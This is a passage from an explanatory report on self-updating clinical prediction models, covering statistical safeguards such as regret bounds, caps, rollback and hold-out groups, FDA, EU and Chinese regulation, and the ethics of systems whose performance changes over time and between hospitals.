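Both scores are on the log-odds scale. The refitted score is optional and comes from a second model that the maker retrains as data accumulate. If a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0, the formula returns the original model's risk unchanged. Learning means adjusting these three numbers, even if the underlying models have millions of parameters.

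The method starts with a probability distribution over a, b and c, centred on the original settings. After each outcome, it uses Bayes' theorem to shift the distribution towards values that would have predicted that outcome better. The maker sets the speed of learning by choosing the distribution's starting width. A narrow distribution keeps the revised model close to the original until there is strong evidence against the original, while a wide one allows the outcomes of a few patients to shift the model.

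Feng and colleagues judge the result by its average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient has an event, a predicted risk of 80% earns a loss of 0.22 and a predicted risk of 20% a loss of 1.61. They then define two kinds of regret:

- Type I regret is the extra average loss from updating instead of keeping the original model.
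- Type II regret is the extra average loss compared with the best sequence of revisions, which anyone could identify only in hindsight.

A locked model has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret can be large if conditions change. Faster updating usually lowers Type II regret and raises Type I regret, so no setting minimises both.

The basic method's limit on Type I regret shrinks roughly in proportion to (d/T) × log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of adjustable values and T is the number of patients. Ignoring constants, with two adjustable values this is about 0.079 after 100 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. The limit holds however the population changes, even if the refitted model is poor. A second version of the method allows the best values of a, b and c to change over time. It follows shifts better, but its limit has an extra term that does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

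In one simulation, the refitted model suddenly got worse because its developer began training it on only the latest 30 patients. The revised predictions also got worse at first, but recovered as the layer learned to give the refitted model less weight.

The researchers also tested the method on 108,002 admissions to the University of California's hospitals in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

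| Model | Average AUC | Average calibration error index (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked original | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Adjustable layer on the original only | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Refitted model without the layer | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Original and refitted model, basic layer | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Original and refitted model, layer that allows for change | 0.925 | 0.482 |

The gain in AUC came from refitting. The layer improved calibration and added a limit on regret, which refitting alone does not have. The locked model was also a weak baseline, since its developers had trained it on 2,500 admissions with only 92 cases of COPD, while the refitted model eventually learned from more than 40 times as many admissions. A hospital that already had a well-trained model would probably see a smaller gain.

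### What an average can hide

A limit on average loss can allow much larger losses in one month or one group of patients. Suppose the maker limits the extra average loss from updating to 0.005 over 24 months. The system could meet this limit by matching the original for 23 months and being worse by 0.12 in the remaining one, or by matching it for 95% of patients and being worse by 0.10 for the other 5%. If the updated system did better than the original for most patients, these losses could be even larger without exceeding the limit.

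Feng and colleagues found unequal benefits in a simulation where a minority group made up 20% of patients. A shared layer lowered the calibration error index to 0.176 for the majority but only to 0.590 for the minority, although both had been much worse with the locked model. Letting the layer adjust to each group separately narrowed the gap, to 0.233 for the majority and 0.498 for the minority, but the majority lost some accuracy. The guarantee covers a group only if the hospital runs a separate copy of the method on that group's patients. That copy learns from fewer people, so for a group that makes up 20% of 10,000 patients, the limit in the earlier calculation would be about four times as loose.

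Both kinds of regret are also calculated from recorded outcomes. In the earlier group of 140 patients, the risk without help was 50%, but the recorded risk was 35% because staff had rescued 21 of them. On those records, a prediction of 50% has an average loss of 0.693, and a prediction of 35% has an average loss of 0.647. An update from 50% to 35% therefore counts as an improvement and adds nothing to Type I regret, even if the patients lose their alerts as a result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs true outcomes. They suggest waiting until later records have corrected missed diagnoses, or withholding predictions from a random sample of patients.

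### Capping how far the system can move

Engineering limits need no assumptions about how the population changes. The simplest is a cap on how far each update can move the estimate. In the one-number system, a run of 50 false outcomes raised the estimate from 10% to about 46%. If the software capped movement at half a percentage point a day, the same 50 outcomes arriving on one day would raise it to only 10.5%. But the cap slows drift without limiting its total size, so thirty days of faulty records could still move the estimate by 15 points, much as a series of small permitted losses leads to bio-creep.

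Capping the estimate's total distance from its original value closes that gap. If the estimate has to stay between 7% and 13%, the 50 false outcomes can raise it only to 13%. After the repair, it takes about 40 patients on average, instead of almost 290, for the estimate to fall below the 12% alert threshold. But if the true risk rises to 20%, the cap also holds the estimate at 13%, which is then too low.

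Limiting how far a neural network's parameters can move gives little protection, because a small change in them can have a large effect on some patients' scores. A cap on changes in the output is easier to interpret and, unlike a limit on average loss, applies to each patient. Suppose the software runs a frozen copy of the approved model and keeps the live score within 0.2 of the copy's score on the log-odds scale. A patient whom the copy scores at 30% can then receive a live score between about 26% and 34%. If the alert threshold is 30%, every patient whom the copy scores above about 34% will trigger an alert, and no patient whom it scores below about 26% will.

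Capping how far updates can move a model's predictions from those of a frozen copy keeps the model only as safe as the frozen copy itself. At Northwell, survival after admission with COVID-19 rose from 77% to 89%, a change of nearly 0.9 in log-odds. If the patients' findings had stayed the same, a cap of 0.2 in log-odds would have blocked more than three quarters of the correction the models needed.

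Freezing most of a network involves the same trade-off. When Burgon and colleagues let only the last layer of the chest X-ray model change, it adapted too little but kept its performance on earlier test data. They suggest that stability matters most for models that change often, while a model retrained occasionally on large and varied datasets can be allowed to adapt more freely. Keeping old cases in each update has a similar stabilising effect, as the experiment with COVID-19 scans from two hospitals showed.

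### Pulling the system back

A softer limit draws the system a little way back towards the original at every update. For the one-number system, the rule becomes:

new estimate = old estimate + s × (outcome − old estimate) + r × (original estimate − old estimate)

Pulling a model's risk estimate back toward its original value makes it more stable but can stop it from fully adjusting to a real change. For example, a model starts with a correct estimate of 10% and moves it 1% of the way toward each new outcome (s = 0.01). If each update also moves the estimate 1% of the way back toward 10% (r = 0.01), its standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 1.5 percentage points. But if the true risk rises to 20%, the estimate settles around 15%.

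Engineers have studied stronger versions of this in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts itself to incoming images without being given the correct labels. Errors can then build up until the model gives nearly every image one of a few labels. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a simple cure, restoring the original parameters at regular intervals, but this also erases whatever the model has usefully learned. The paper instead proposes resetting only when predictions become concentrated in too few labels, starting with the layers closest to the output.

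Resets can also lower accuracy. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a method that reset its model every 1,000 rounds lost significant accuracy after each reset. The same paper examined a method that restores a random share of the parameters at every update. The best share varied by dataset, and a share tuned on one dataset brought only marginal gains on the others. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that on one hard image benchmark, every method with resets did worse than a comparable method without them. Resetting to the original model does harm if that model performs poorly on the new images.

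None of these experiments used a clinical system, but a hospital that restores an old version faces the same problem. The hospital should first run the old version silently on current patients, since it may now perform worse than the version it would replace.

### Rollback, delay and human approval

Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. To do this quickly, the maker has to store every version complete with its parameters, alert threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. The maker also has to remove the records that caused the error. Suppose the true risk of an event is 10%, and a system retrains on its last 1,000 patients, 50 of whom were falsely recorded as having the event. The other 950 include about 95 real events, so the recorded rate is about 14.5%. If the maker restores the old version but keeps the false records, the system will learn the same error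 at the next update. The previous version may also not be the right one to restore. If ten updates in a row each made the system slightly worse by the same amount, going back one version undoes only a tenth of the damage.

Delaying the release of each update gives staff time to notice a broken link or correct a diagnosis before the error affects anyone. Meanwhile, the new version can run silently beside the live one, and the maker can collect the outcomes needed for a proper test. But a one-month delay also makes the system respond a month late to a new scanner or infection.

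A person can approve each release, but is unlikely to find much that the automatic test missed if they look at the same figures. Choosing the best-looking of several candidates also brings back the false improvements that Sunaryono measured. A reviewer adds more by checking what the figures don't measure, such as whether the recorded outcome still reflects the health goal. Feng and colleagues concluded that their own two error-controlling policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested that a solution might be a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

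### Withholding predictions from some patients

A system needs outcomes from patients whose clinicians did not see its predictions, so that it can learn what happens without its influence. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing this hold-out group at random and training each new version only on its data. These patients can receive any treatment, but their doctors decide without seeing the score. In the group of 140, outcomes among held-out patients would reflect the true risk of 50%.

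The main example is a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. When aspirin prevents pre-eclampsia, the records make the woman's original risk look lower than it was. Training only on women who had a score but no aspirin would not solve this, because their doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

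A larger hold-out group makes the next version more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N patients as:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here n is the size of the hold-out group, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n people. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 patients. Without a score, 10% of patients have the event, and a score trained on n people lowers this to 8% plus 4/n.

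| Patients held out | Events among them | Events among the others | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 836 | 886 |
| 1,400 | 140 | 713 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 404 | 904 |

The best group size for training the new version is about 1,400 patients. If the hospital had also used the new score for these patients, about 24 fewer of them would have had the event. They go without it for the benefit of later patients, because the hospital can train the new version only after it knows their outcomes.

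Hold-out groups are less of a burden in large populations. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss from imperfect prediction grows in proportion to the number of patients, N, if the maker either never updates the score or retrains it on contaminated data. With hold-out groups, the loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so a thousand times as many patients bring only a hundred times the loss. They assume that risks change gradually and that a more accurate score always leads to better care.

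Withholding scores from some patients has two practical problems. First, doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which findings raise the score and apply this to the patients without scores. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or practices would reduce that effect. Second, data accumulates slowly. If a hospital sees 100 suitable patients a week, withholds scores from 5% of them and finds the outcome in 2% of that group, it will record about one case with the outcome every ten weeks. A system that learned only from these patients would have too little data for meaningful weekly updates.

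*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out group.

| Who goes without predictions | Value of the data | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | Represents all patients | Patients do not consent, and doctors lack information that could help them |
| Hospitals or areas chosen at random | Weaker if the chosen places are unusual | Care depends on where a patient lives, also without individual consent |
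| Volunteers | Biased, because volunteers differ from other patients | Patients choose freely, but everyone else gets a less accurate score |

Once a score has proved useful, a hold-out group is harder to defend than a randomised drug trial. Doctors in a trial do not know in advance which treatment is better, whereas patients in a hold-out group go without a useful score so that it can be kept accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that a hold-out group confines the harm to a limited number of people, while a score trained on contaminated data is inaccurate for everyone. This argument fails if leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, because k₁ in their formula is then infinite and no hold-out group is small enough.

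Chislett and colleagues think that whether scores can ethically be withheld from a hold-out group of patients depends on how soon and how badly a missing score could hurt someone. They find a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that general practitioners can consult for a patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. The harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow to appear, and doctors have plenty of other information. They call a hold-out group a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, for a widely used American sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes, because the patients are already very ill and a missed warning could kill them.

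The more often an alarm saves lives, the more it contaminates its own records. The maker of a sepsis alarm would have to either estimate the effect of treatment from detailed records or update the model rarely and accept that it will become less accurate over time. Chislett and colleagues say British hospitals mostly cannot supply such detailed records.

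## What do regulators allow?

In the United States, a medical device may change itself in use if its maker has planned the changes and the FDA has authorised the plan. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. China requires the algorithm to stay locked in use, so makers there must prepare every update outside clinical care.

### How the American plan came about

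In the US, device makers normally have to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A system that made such a change every night would need 365 submissions a year. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. The maker lists these changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

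The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

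FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The 2025 reissue keeps these parts.

Plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding. But once a maker has an authorised plan, a significant change outside it will probably need a new submission, and selling a device that deviates from the plan can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

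### Changes that the device makes by itself

The FDA's 2024 guidance expressly covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls continuous learning. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, agency staff confirmed that it applies to continuously learning devices.

This lets makers apply but does not guarantee approval. The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic changes, though it notes that these are more complex to assess. It suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can do and urges them to discuss such plans with reviewers before filing. A maker could propose the cap described earlier, which keeps every live score within a fixed distance of a frozen copy's score.

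The plan also has to give the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. It accepts retraining on new data of the same type, from the same intended population, as a suitable change, so the recommendation does not rule out online learning, even though nobody can list in advance what a system will learn. The maker has to specify the retraining method and the performance that the result must reach, not the future parameters.

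Some learning needs no PCCP, because it happens within the design that the FDA cleared, as with the automated insulin systems described earlier.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices, some of which appear in the next table.

| Device | What the maker does | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Retrains the model as planned, which cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the agreed margin | No |
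| The same alarm | Finds that the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, and wants to claim this | Yes |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrains the model for one group of patients at particular sites, as planned | No |
| The same ventilator software | Carries out the planned retraining but uses a different reference standard | Yes |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Uses the same images to teach it to find air around a collapsed lung | Yes |

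The second row matters most for a learning system. An update can give a model a useful new ability without a design change, but the maker cannot market that ability under a plan that did not include it.

The fourth row applies to label quality. If the maker promised in the plan that a panel of specialists would judge outcomes but then used billing codes, the retraining would no longer follow the plan, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

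### Changes that differ between sites

A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals or for different patients. The maker has to say which local conditions justify a separate version. The device's instructions should describe the version in use at each site, including its current performance and how the maker changed it.

These duties become demanding when updates are frequent. If a maker retrained a separate copy every month for each of 100 hospitals, it would have 1,200 versions a year to test and document. A copy that changed after every patient would be even harder to test, because its performance could change before anyone had enough outcomes to measure it. The FDA leaves room for continuous updates, but its guidance does not explain how to give users a current performance summary for such a system.

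### What the FDA expects from testing

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose the original catches 80% of cases, an earlier update raised this to 88%, and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points in either comparison. A new version that caught 78% would pass a comparison with the original alone, but it would have to catch at least 86% to pass the comparison with the last version, which protects the earlier gain. Comparing with the original also limits bio-creep, the decline that can build up when each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before.

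The FDA leaves the size of the margin to each plan and writes it as "z%" in the intensive-care example. A bad update could still pass both comparisons by chance, and this risk grows with the number of tests. A plan for frequent updates would therefore still need one of the statistical approval policies discussed earlier.

The maker has to keep test data away from the people and software that develop the updates. The FDA asks how the maker will keep developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse, and how it will check that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. The plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and withholding the update if a version misses its targets and the maker cannot resolve the problem.

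In the guidance's appendix, the FDA comes close to addressing contaminated outcomes by asking whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur together. They occur together in the earlier example, where a false sepsis alert persuades a doctor to record sepsis. However, the FDA presents the appendix questions as examples, and not all of them apply to every device, so this one would protect patients only if a reviewer pursued it.

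Section 515C also limits how drift could spread from one product to another. Many American devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a device that had slowly worsened could become the standard for its successors. The maker can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

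### Rollback

The FDA asks makers about rollback but does not make it a fixed requirement. The last item in the appendix is whether there will be criteria or a plan for resetting devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". Other items cover how the maker will respond to unexpected faults and track adverse events for different updates.

This is weak protection for a device that updates automatically. Withholding a version that fails its test does not protect patients from a version that passes and later causes harm. A maker could satisfy the wording by explaining why rollback does not apply, although reviewers can reject that explanation. The guidance also sets no deadline for restoring an earlier version and does not say who should decide to restore it.

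### An authorised plan that involves no learning in use

Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, had one of the first authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA authorised the product in February 2020, and in its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the agency highlighted the maker's use of a PCCP for future modifications. The maker develops and tests each new version before releasing it, and the software does not retrain itself on patients' scans.

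Having a PCCP therefore doesn't mean that a device learns in use. The plan may just let the manufacturer release updates without a new submission for each one. In the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer also does the retraining. The FDA lets developers of self-updating devices propose a plan, but its guidance gives them no worked example to follow.

### Generative AI and the offer of more monitoring

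On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It is not guidance and imposes no requirements. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes a problem with testing these devices. Testers usually try a representative sample of a software product's inputs and outputs, but a generative device may have too many for this to be practical.

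The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm that it performs well in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently on real cases or having clinicians judge its answers. After release, the maker might repeat the standard tests, ask clinicians to review samples of its output and watch for declining performance.

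The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when authorising generative AI-enabled medical devices if the maker agreed to strong monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

In a hypothetical example of such a trade, a device appears to catch 80% of cases. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way if the maker tested it on 400 cases, but about 8 points with only 100. The maker could collect the other 300 cases after release, but if 2% of patients have the condition, this would take 15,000 patients. If the device really caught only 72%, it would miss about 24 more of those 300 cases than expected.

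The trade may still be worthwhile if the device helps many other patients or if the alternative is no device at all. It is harder to justify for a device that keeps learning, because the 300 later cases would come from a series of versions, most of which the maker would already have replaced. The trade also depends on monitoring actually being done, and the hospital surveys described earlier suggest that it is often limited.

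In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not say whether the FDA has the legal power to impose the monitoring it describes, and that some of the ideas may need new authority. Lenz also questions whether the FDA will accept later data in place of some early evidence. The agency made the same offer in its general guidance on benefits and risks, but Lenz reports that it has been reluctant to accept such data in practice.

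Lenz also points to a gap in the current quality rules, which require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes. A generative device's performance may drift without any distinct design change. The same gap applies to drift from learning, unless the maker's plan treats each automatic update as a change that needs testing.

Many generative devices rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. The device's answers could then change even though it has learned nothing from patients and its maker has altered nothing. According to Covington, the FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. A frozen copy would help against such updates only if the supplier kept the old model available.

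### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate these devices. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported part of the proposal. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) backs a risk framework based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, but warns that poorly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, also called for oversight in proportion to risk.

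Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups wanted the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before release, this dispute over responsibility would become more pressing, because someone would have to pay for the extra monitoring and act on its results.

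An FDA decision on generative devices may be years away. The agency took more than five years to get from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and Covington expects that generative devices could follow a similar path.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to check it before sale. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the maker specified it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This is close to the American PCCP, and it lets a device change itself within limits that an assessor has already examined.

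Unlike section 515C, Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs may influence the data used later. Developers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The duty clearly covers error amplification. It less clearly covers the case where a correct warning leads staff to save a patient, because the first output was not biased. The update that follows may still underestimate the risk of similar patients, and a strict assessor could treat that as part of the loop, but the wording is open to dispute. "As far as possible" sets no measurable limit, so the maker and the assessor would have to agree on how much contamination is tolerable.

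A change that is acceptable under the AI Act may still need approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If a notified body has approved a device's technical documentation, that regulation requires further approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Both laws apply together, so a maker would have to get its planned changes agreed under each.

For now, device law matters more than the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 15 and 43, do not yet bind device makers in December 2026. As adopted, the Act applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

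In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk rules would no longer apply to them directly. If legislators adopted that change, the protection against feedback loops would depend on whether the EU wrote it into later rules for devices.

### China

China is more restrictive. Its regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow adaptive learning in practical use, according to the review of Chinese device rules cited earlier, so its conditions apply only to updates that makers prepare outside the clinic.

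When a model is updated only with new training data, the regulator treats the update as a major change, which needs regulatory approval, if the model's performance differs significantly from before. If the difference is not significant, the maker can handle the update as a minor change through its own quality system.

This rule prevents a device from drifting through its own updates between releases. But it has a weakness as a test of prepared updates, because two versions can differ in quality without the difference being statistically significant. Suppose a maker tests both versions on 100 patients with a disease. The old version catches 80. The new one misses 9 of those but catches 3 the old one missed, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%. This difference would not be significant at the 5% level in a standard test for paired results.

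When an update is tested for significant differences, a small test set makes it easier for a worse version to count as a minor change. Reviewers can reduce this problem by requiring a large enough test set and comparing every update with the last registered version. A non-inferiority test instead requires the maker to show that any loss in performance is smaller than a set margin, which is harder to do with a small test set.

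### Should regulators watch the device or the whole system?

All these rules focus on the device and its planned changes. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued that this focus is too narrow and urged regulators to prioritize continuous risk monitoring over planning for future changes to algorithms. A plan covers the changes its maker expects, but small updates or new kinds of data can cause large errors that nobody foresaw.

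The FDA's 2024 guidance cites *The need for a system view* (2020), an article on medical AI software. The article argues that regulators should assess the whole system in which a device is used, not just the software, because the device's effect on patients depends on who uses it, how far they trust it, what training they have and how the hospital organises care.

The argument is especially strong for learning devices, because how staff respond also affects what the device learns. The earlier group of patients, for example, has a 50% risk of deterioration without help. If staff at one hospital act on the alerts and prevent 30% of the deteriorations, its records will show a risk of 35%. If staff at another hospital ignore the alerts, its records will show 50%. When each hospital's copy retrains on its own records with an alert threshold of 40%, the first copy will stop flagging these patients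 and the second will continue. Because the software, the plan and the patients were the same at both hospitals, a test of the original device could not have shown which copy would stop.

The main reply is that regulators cannot provide this kind of oversight. The FDA authorises products and does not generally regulate how doctors practise medicine. It would need information about staffing, training and habits, which differ between hospitals and change over time. If each of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices were used at 100 hospitals, the FDA would have 145,000 combinations of device and hospital to assess. Gerke and colleagues acknowledge that a system view poses serious challenges for agencies used to regulating products.

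A regulator can't inspect every combination of learning device and hospital staff, but it could ask the device's maker to test updates under several plausible staff responses, including one in which staff ignore every alert and one in which they act on all of them. If the updates stayed safe only when staff behaved in a certain way, the update plan could require each hospital to measure that behaviour before switching learning on. The regulator would then review one set of tests and one condition of use instead of thousands of hospitals.

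Such a requirement would fit within a PCCP, which already allows for local changes, monitoring and limits on automatic updates. It would still depend on hospitals to collect the data and on makers to act on them. It would also miss responses that nobody thought to test, a part of the system view that no advance plan can fully address.

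## What are clinicians and patients owed when a system keeps changing?

Regulators decide whether a maker may sell a changing system and how much it may change. They mostly leave open what patients should be told about it, what doctors need to know to use it well, and who is responsible for the harm if it learns something wrong.

### Change over time and differences between copies

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish two kinds of variation. "Diachronic evolution" is change in one system over time, so the same record may get one result in March and another in June. "Synchronic variation" is a difference between copies of a system at the same moment, so two hospitals may get different results for the same record. They think earlier writing on the ethics of these systems noticed the first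 kind but largely missed the second.

Copies of a system diverge when each learns from its own patients, as the two copies of the one-number system did. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that regulators would have to monitor every copy, and that having more copies makes it more likely that one will fail badly and discredit the rest. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, a maker with 100 copies would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure that year.

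Makers can sometimes remove the difference through federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train one shared model while each keeps its own records. But a failure of the shared model would affect all 100 hospitals at once. If it had the same 1% yearly chance of failing as each separate model, an average of one hospital a year would be affected either way, but pooling would replace fairly frequent small failures with a rare large one. Federated learning also needs computing equipment that some clinics cannot afford.

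### Fairness between patients

Hatherley and Sparrow see little unfairness in change over time itself, because they hope that proper regulation will make later versions better. Medicine has always served later patients better than earlier ones, and few people call that unjust. But this argument depends on later versions actually being better. If a system gets worse as it drifts, later patients get worse care than earlier patients got from the same product, and nobody benefits.

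They worry more about differences between hospitals. One hospital's copy of the system may develop a bias against a group of patients when other copies do not. Another copy may stop improving while the rest get better, leaving its hospital with a product that is effectively obsolete.

Pooling can also be unfair. Suppose a finding means a 20% risk at most hospitals but a 40% risk at one that serves a different population and supplies a tenth of the patients. A shared model that cannot tell the hospitals apart would learn a risk of 22%. With an alert threshold of 30%, it would never flag the patients whose risk is 40%, but a local copy would. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore describe the choice between pooled and local learning as partly a choice between the health of dominant groups and that of marginalised ones. In this example, a shared model with a small local correction, like the adjustable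 layer described earlier, would avoid the worst drawbacks of both approaches.

Hospitals already differ in their doctors, scanners and staffing, and patients accept this, so a difference between copies is not wrong in itself. But this is a less convincing excuse for a large difference that the maker could have found, because a maker can run the same thousand cases through every copy in an afternoon, which nobody can do with surgeons. In a May 2026 viewpoint, *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues ask for performance floors and for openness about which site runs which version. A floor would let copies differ while limiting how poorly a copy could perform at any hospital.

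### What a patient can consent to

Hatherley and Sparrow think the question of consent hardly arises when a system only advises a doctor, because doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) describes a common opposing view, "the disclosure thesis", that doctors have a duty to disclose their use of machine learning and are at fault if they do not.

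Consent matters more when the system helps to deliver a treatment, as in robotic surgery. Hatherley and Sparrow list catastrophic forgetting and biases that develop after release among the risks that patients may need to know about. A standard leaflet may not be enough, since a patient who returns after a year, or moves to another hospital, may face different risks from the same product. The maker may not know those risks either. Suppose 2% of patients have had a complication across all versions, and the current version has treated 50 patients without one. Those 50 cases are compatible with a true complication rate of almost 6% for the current version.

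A record of 50 operations leaves just as much uncertainty about a surgeon, and patients still consent to surgery. So consent cannot require an exact figure for the version in use. But last year's results are a fair guide to a surgeon's results this year, because skill rarely collapses overnight, whereas a neural network's performance can collapse after a single update, as it did in the experiment with COVID-19 scans.

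The value of past evidence about a learning system therefore depends largely on how tightly its updates are limited. If the maker has tested every version against a fixed margin, a doctor can tell the patient roughly how far the current version's performance might fall below the published results. Without such a limit, those results may no longer apply to the version in use.

Consent also meets only part of what patients are owed. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call on bioethicists to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties of benefit and justice when medicine uses AI. Consent does not make a harmful update safer or help a hospital whose copy of the system has fallen behind.

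### When a better tool leads to worse decisions

Doctors learn when to trust a tool, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In an invented example, a doctor is right about 80% of patients without help. The tool is good with most patients but poor with those who have kidney disease, so the doctor ignores it for kidney patients and follows it for the rest. An update then makes the tool much better for kidney patients and slightly worse for everyone else.

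| | Tool right, 800 patients without kidney disease | Tool right, 200 patients with kidney disease | Tool alone, all patients | Doctor using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| After it, with old habits | 88% | 98% | 90% | 86.4% |
| After it, with new habits | 88% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

The tool's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but the doctor's decisions get worse until the doctor learns to trust it with kidney patients. That may take a while, because the doctor has stopped paying attention to the tool's results for them. The small loss in the other group is even harder to notice, because a doctor who saw 20 such patients a week would encounter one extra error about every two and a half weeks.

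Hatherley and Sparrow argue that doctors often cannot tell what an update has changed, because the model's workings are opaque and the system may differ subtly each time they use it. Doctors may then trust it too much (automation bias) or too little, as in alert fatigue, when staff stop responding to a type of alert they see too often. Even if doctors are right to rely on the system because it is more accurate than the alternatives, they may struggle to explain to a patient what would have led to a different recommendation.

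To help the doctor in the example, the maker would have to report which kinds of patient now get different results, not just that average accuracy has risen from 84% to 90%. A replay test on stored cases can supply much of that information. The maker can also train the update to preserve what the old version got right, as Ötles and Denton did with their measure of rank-based compatibility. That measure gives equal weight to every pair of patients that the old model ranked correctly, so a high score does not guarantee that an update has preserved the correct rankings for the patients for whom doctors rely on the tool most.

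Lee and colleagues warn that abruptly returning to an earlier version can also disrupt work and create new risks if staff have adapted to the newer one. Even when a hospital rolls back a dangerous version, it still has to tell staff which habits to drop.

### Is a learning system like a trainee?

Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors already cope with tools that change and with equipment that different hospitals set up differently. They answer that a learning system may change faster than doctors can adapt, and without anyone directing the change. This argument is good for a system that updates every night but weaker for one that updates twice a year, since a hospital could brief its staff on each version as it would on a new treatment guideline.

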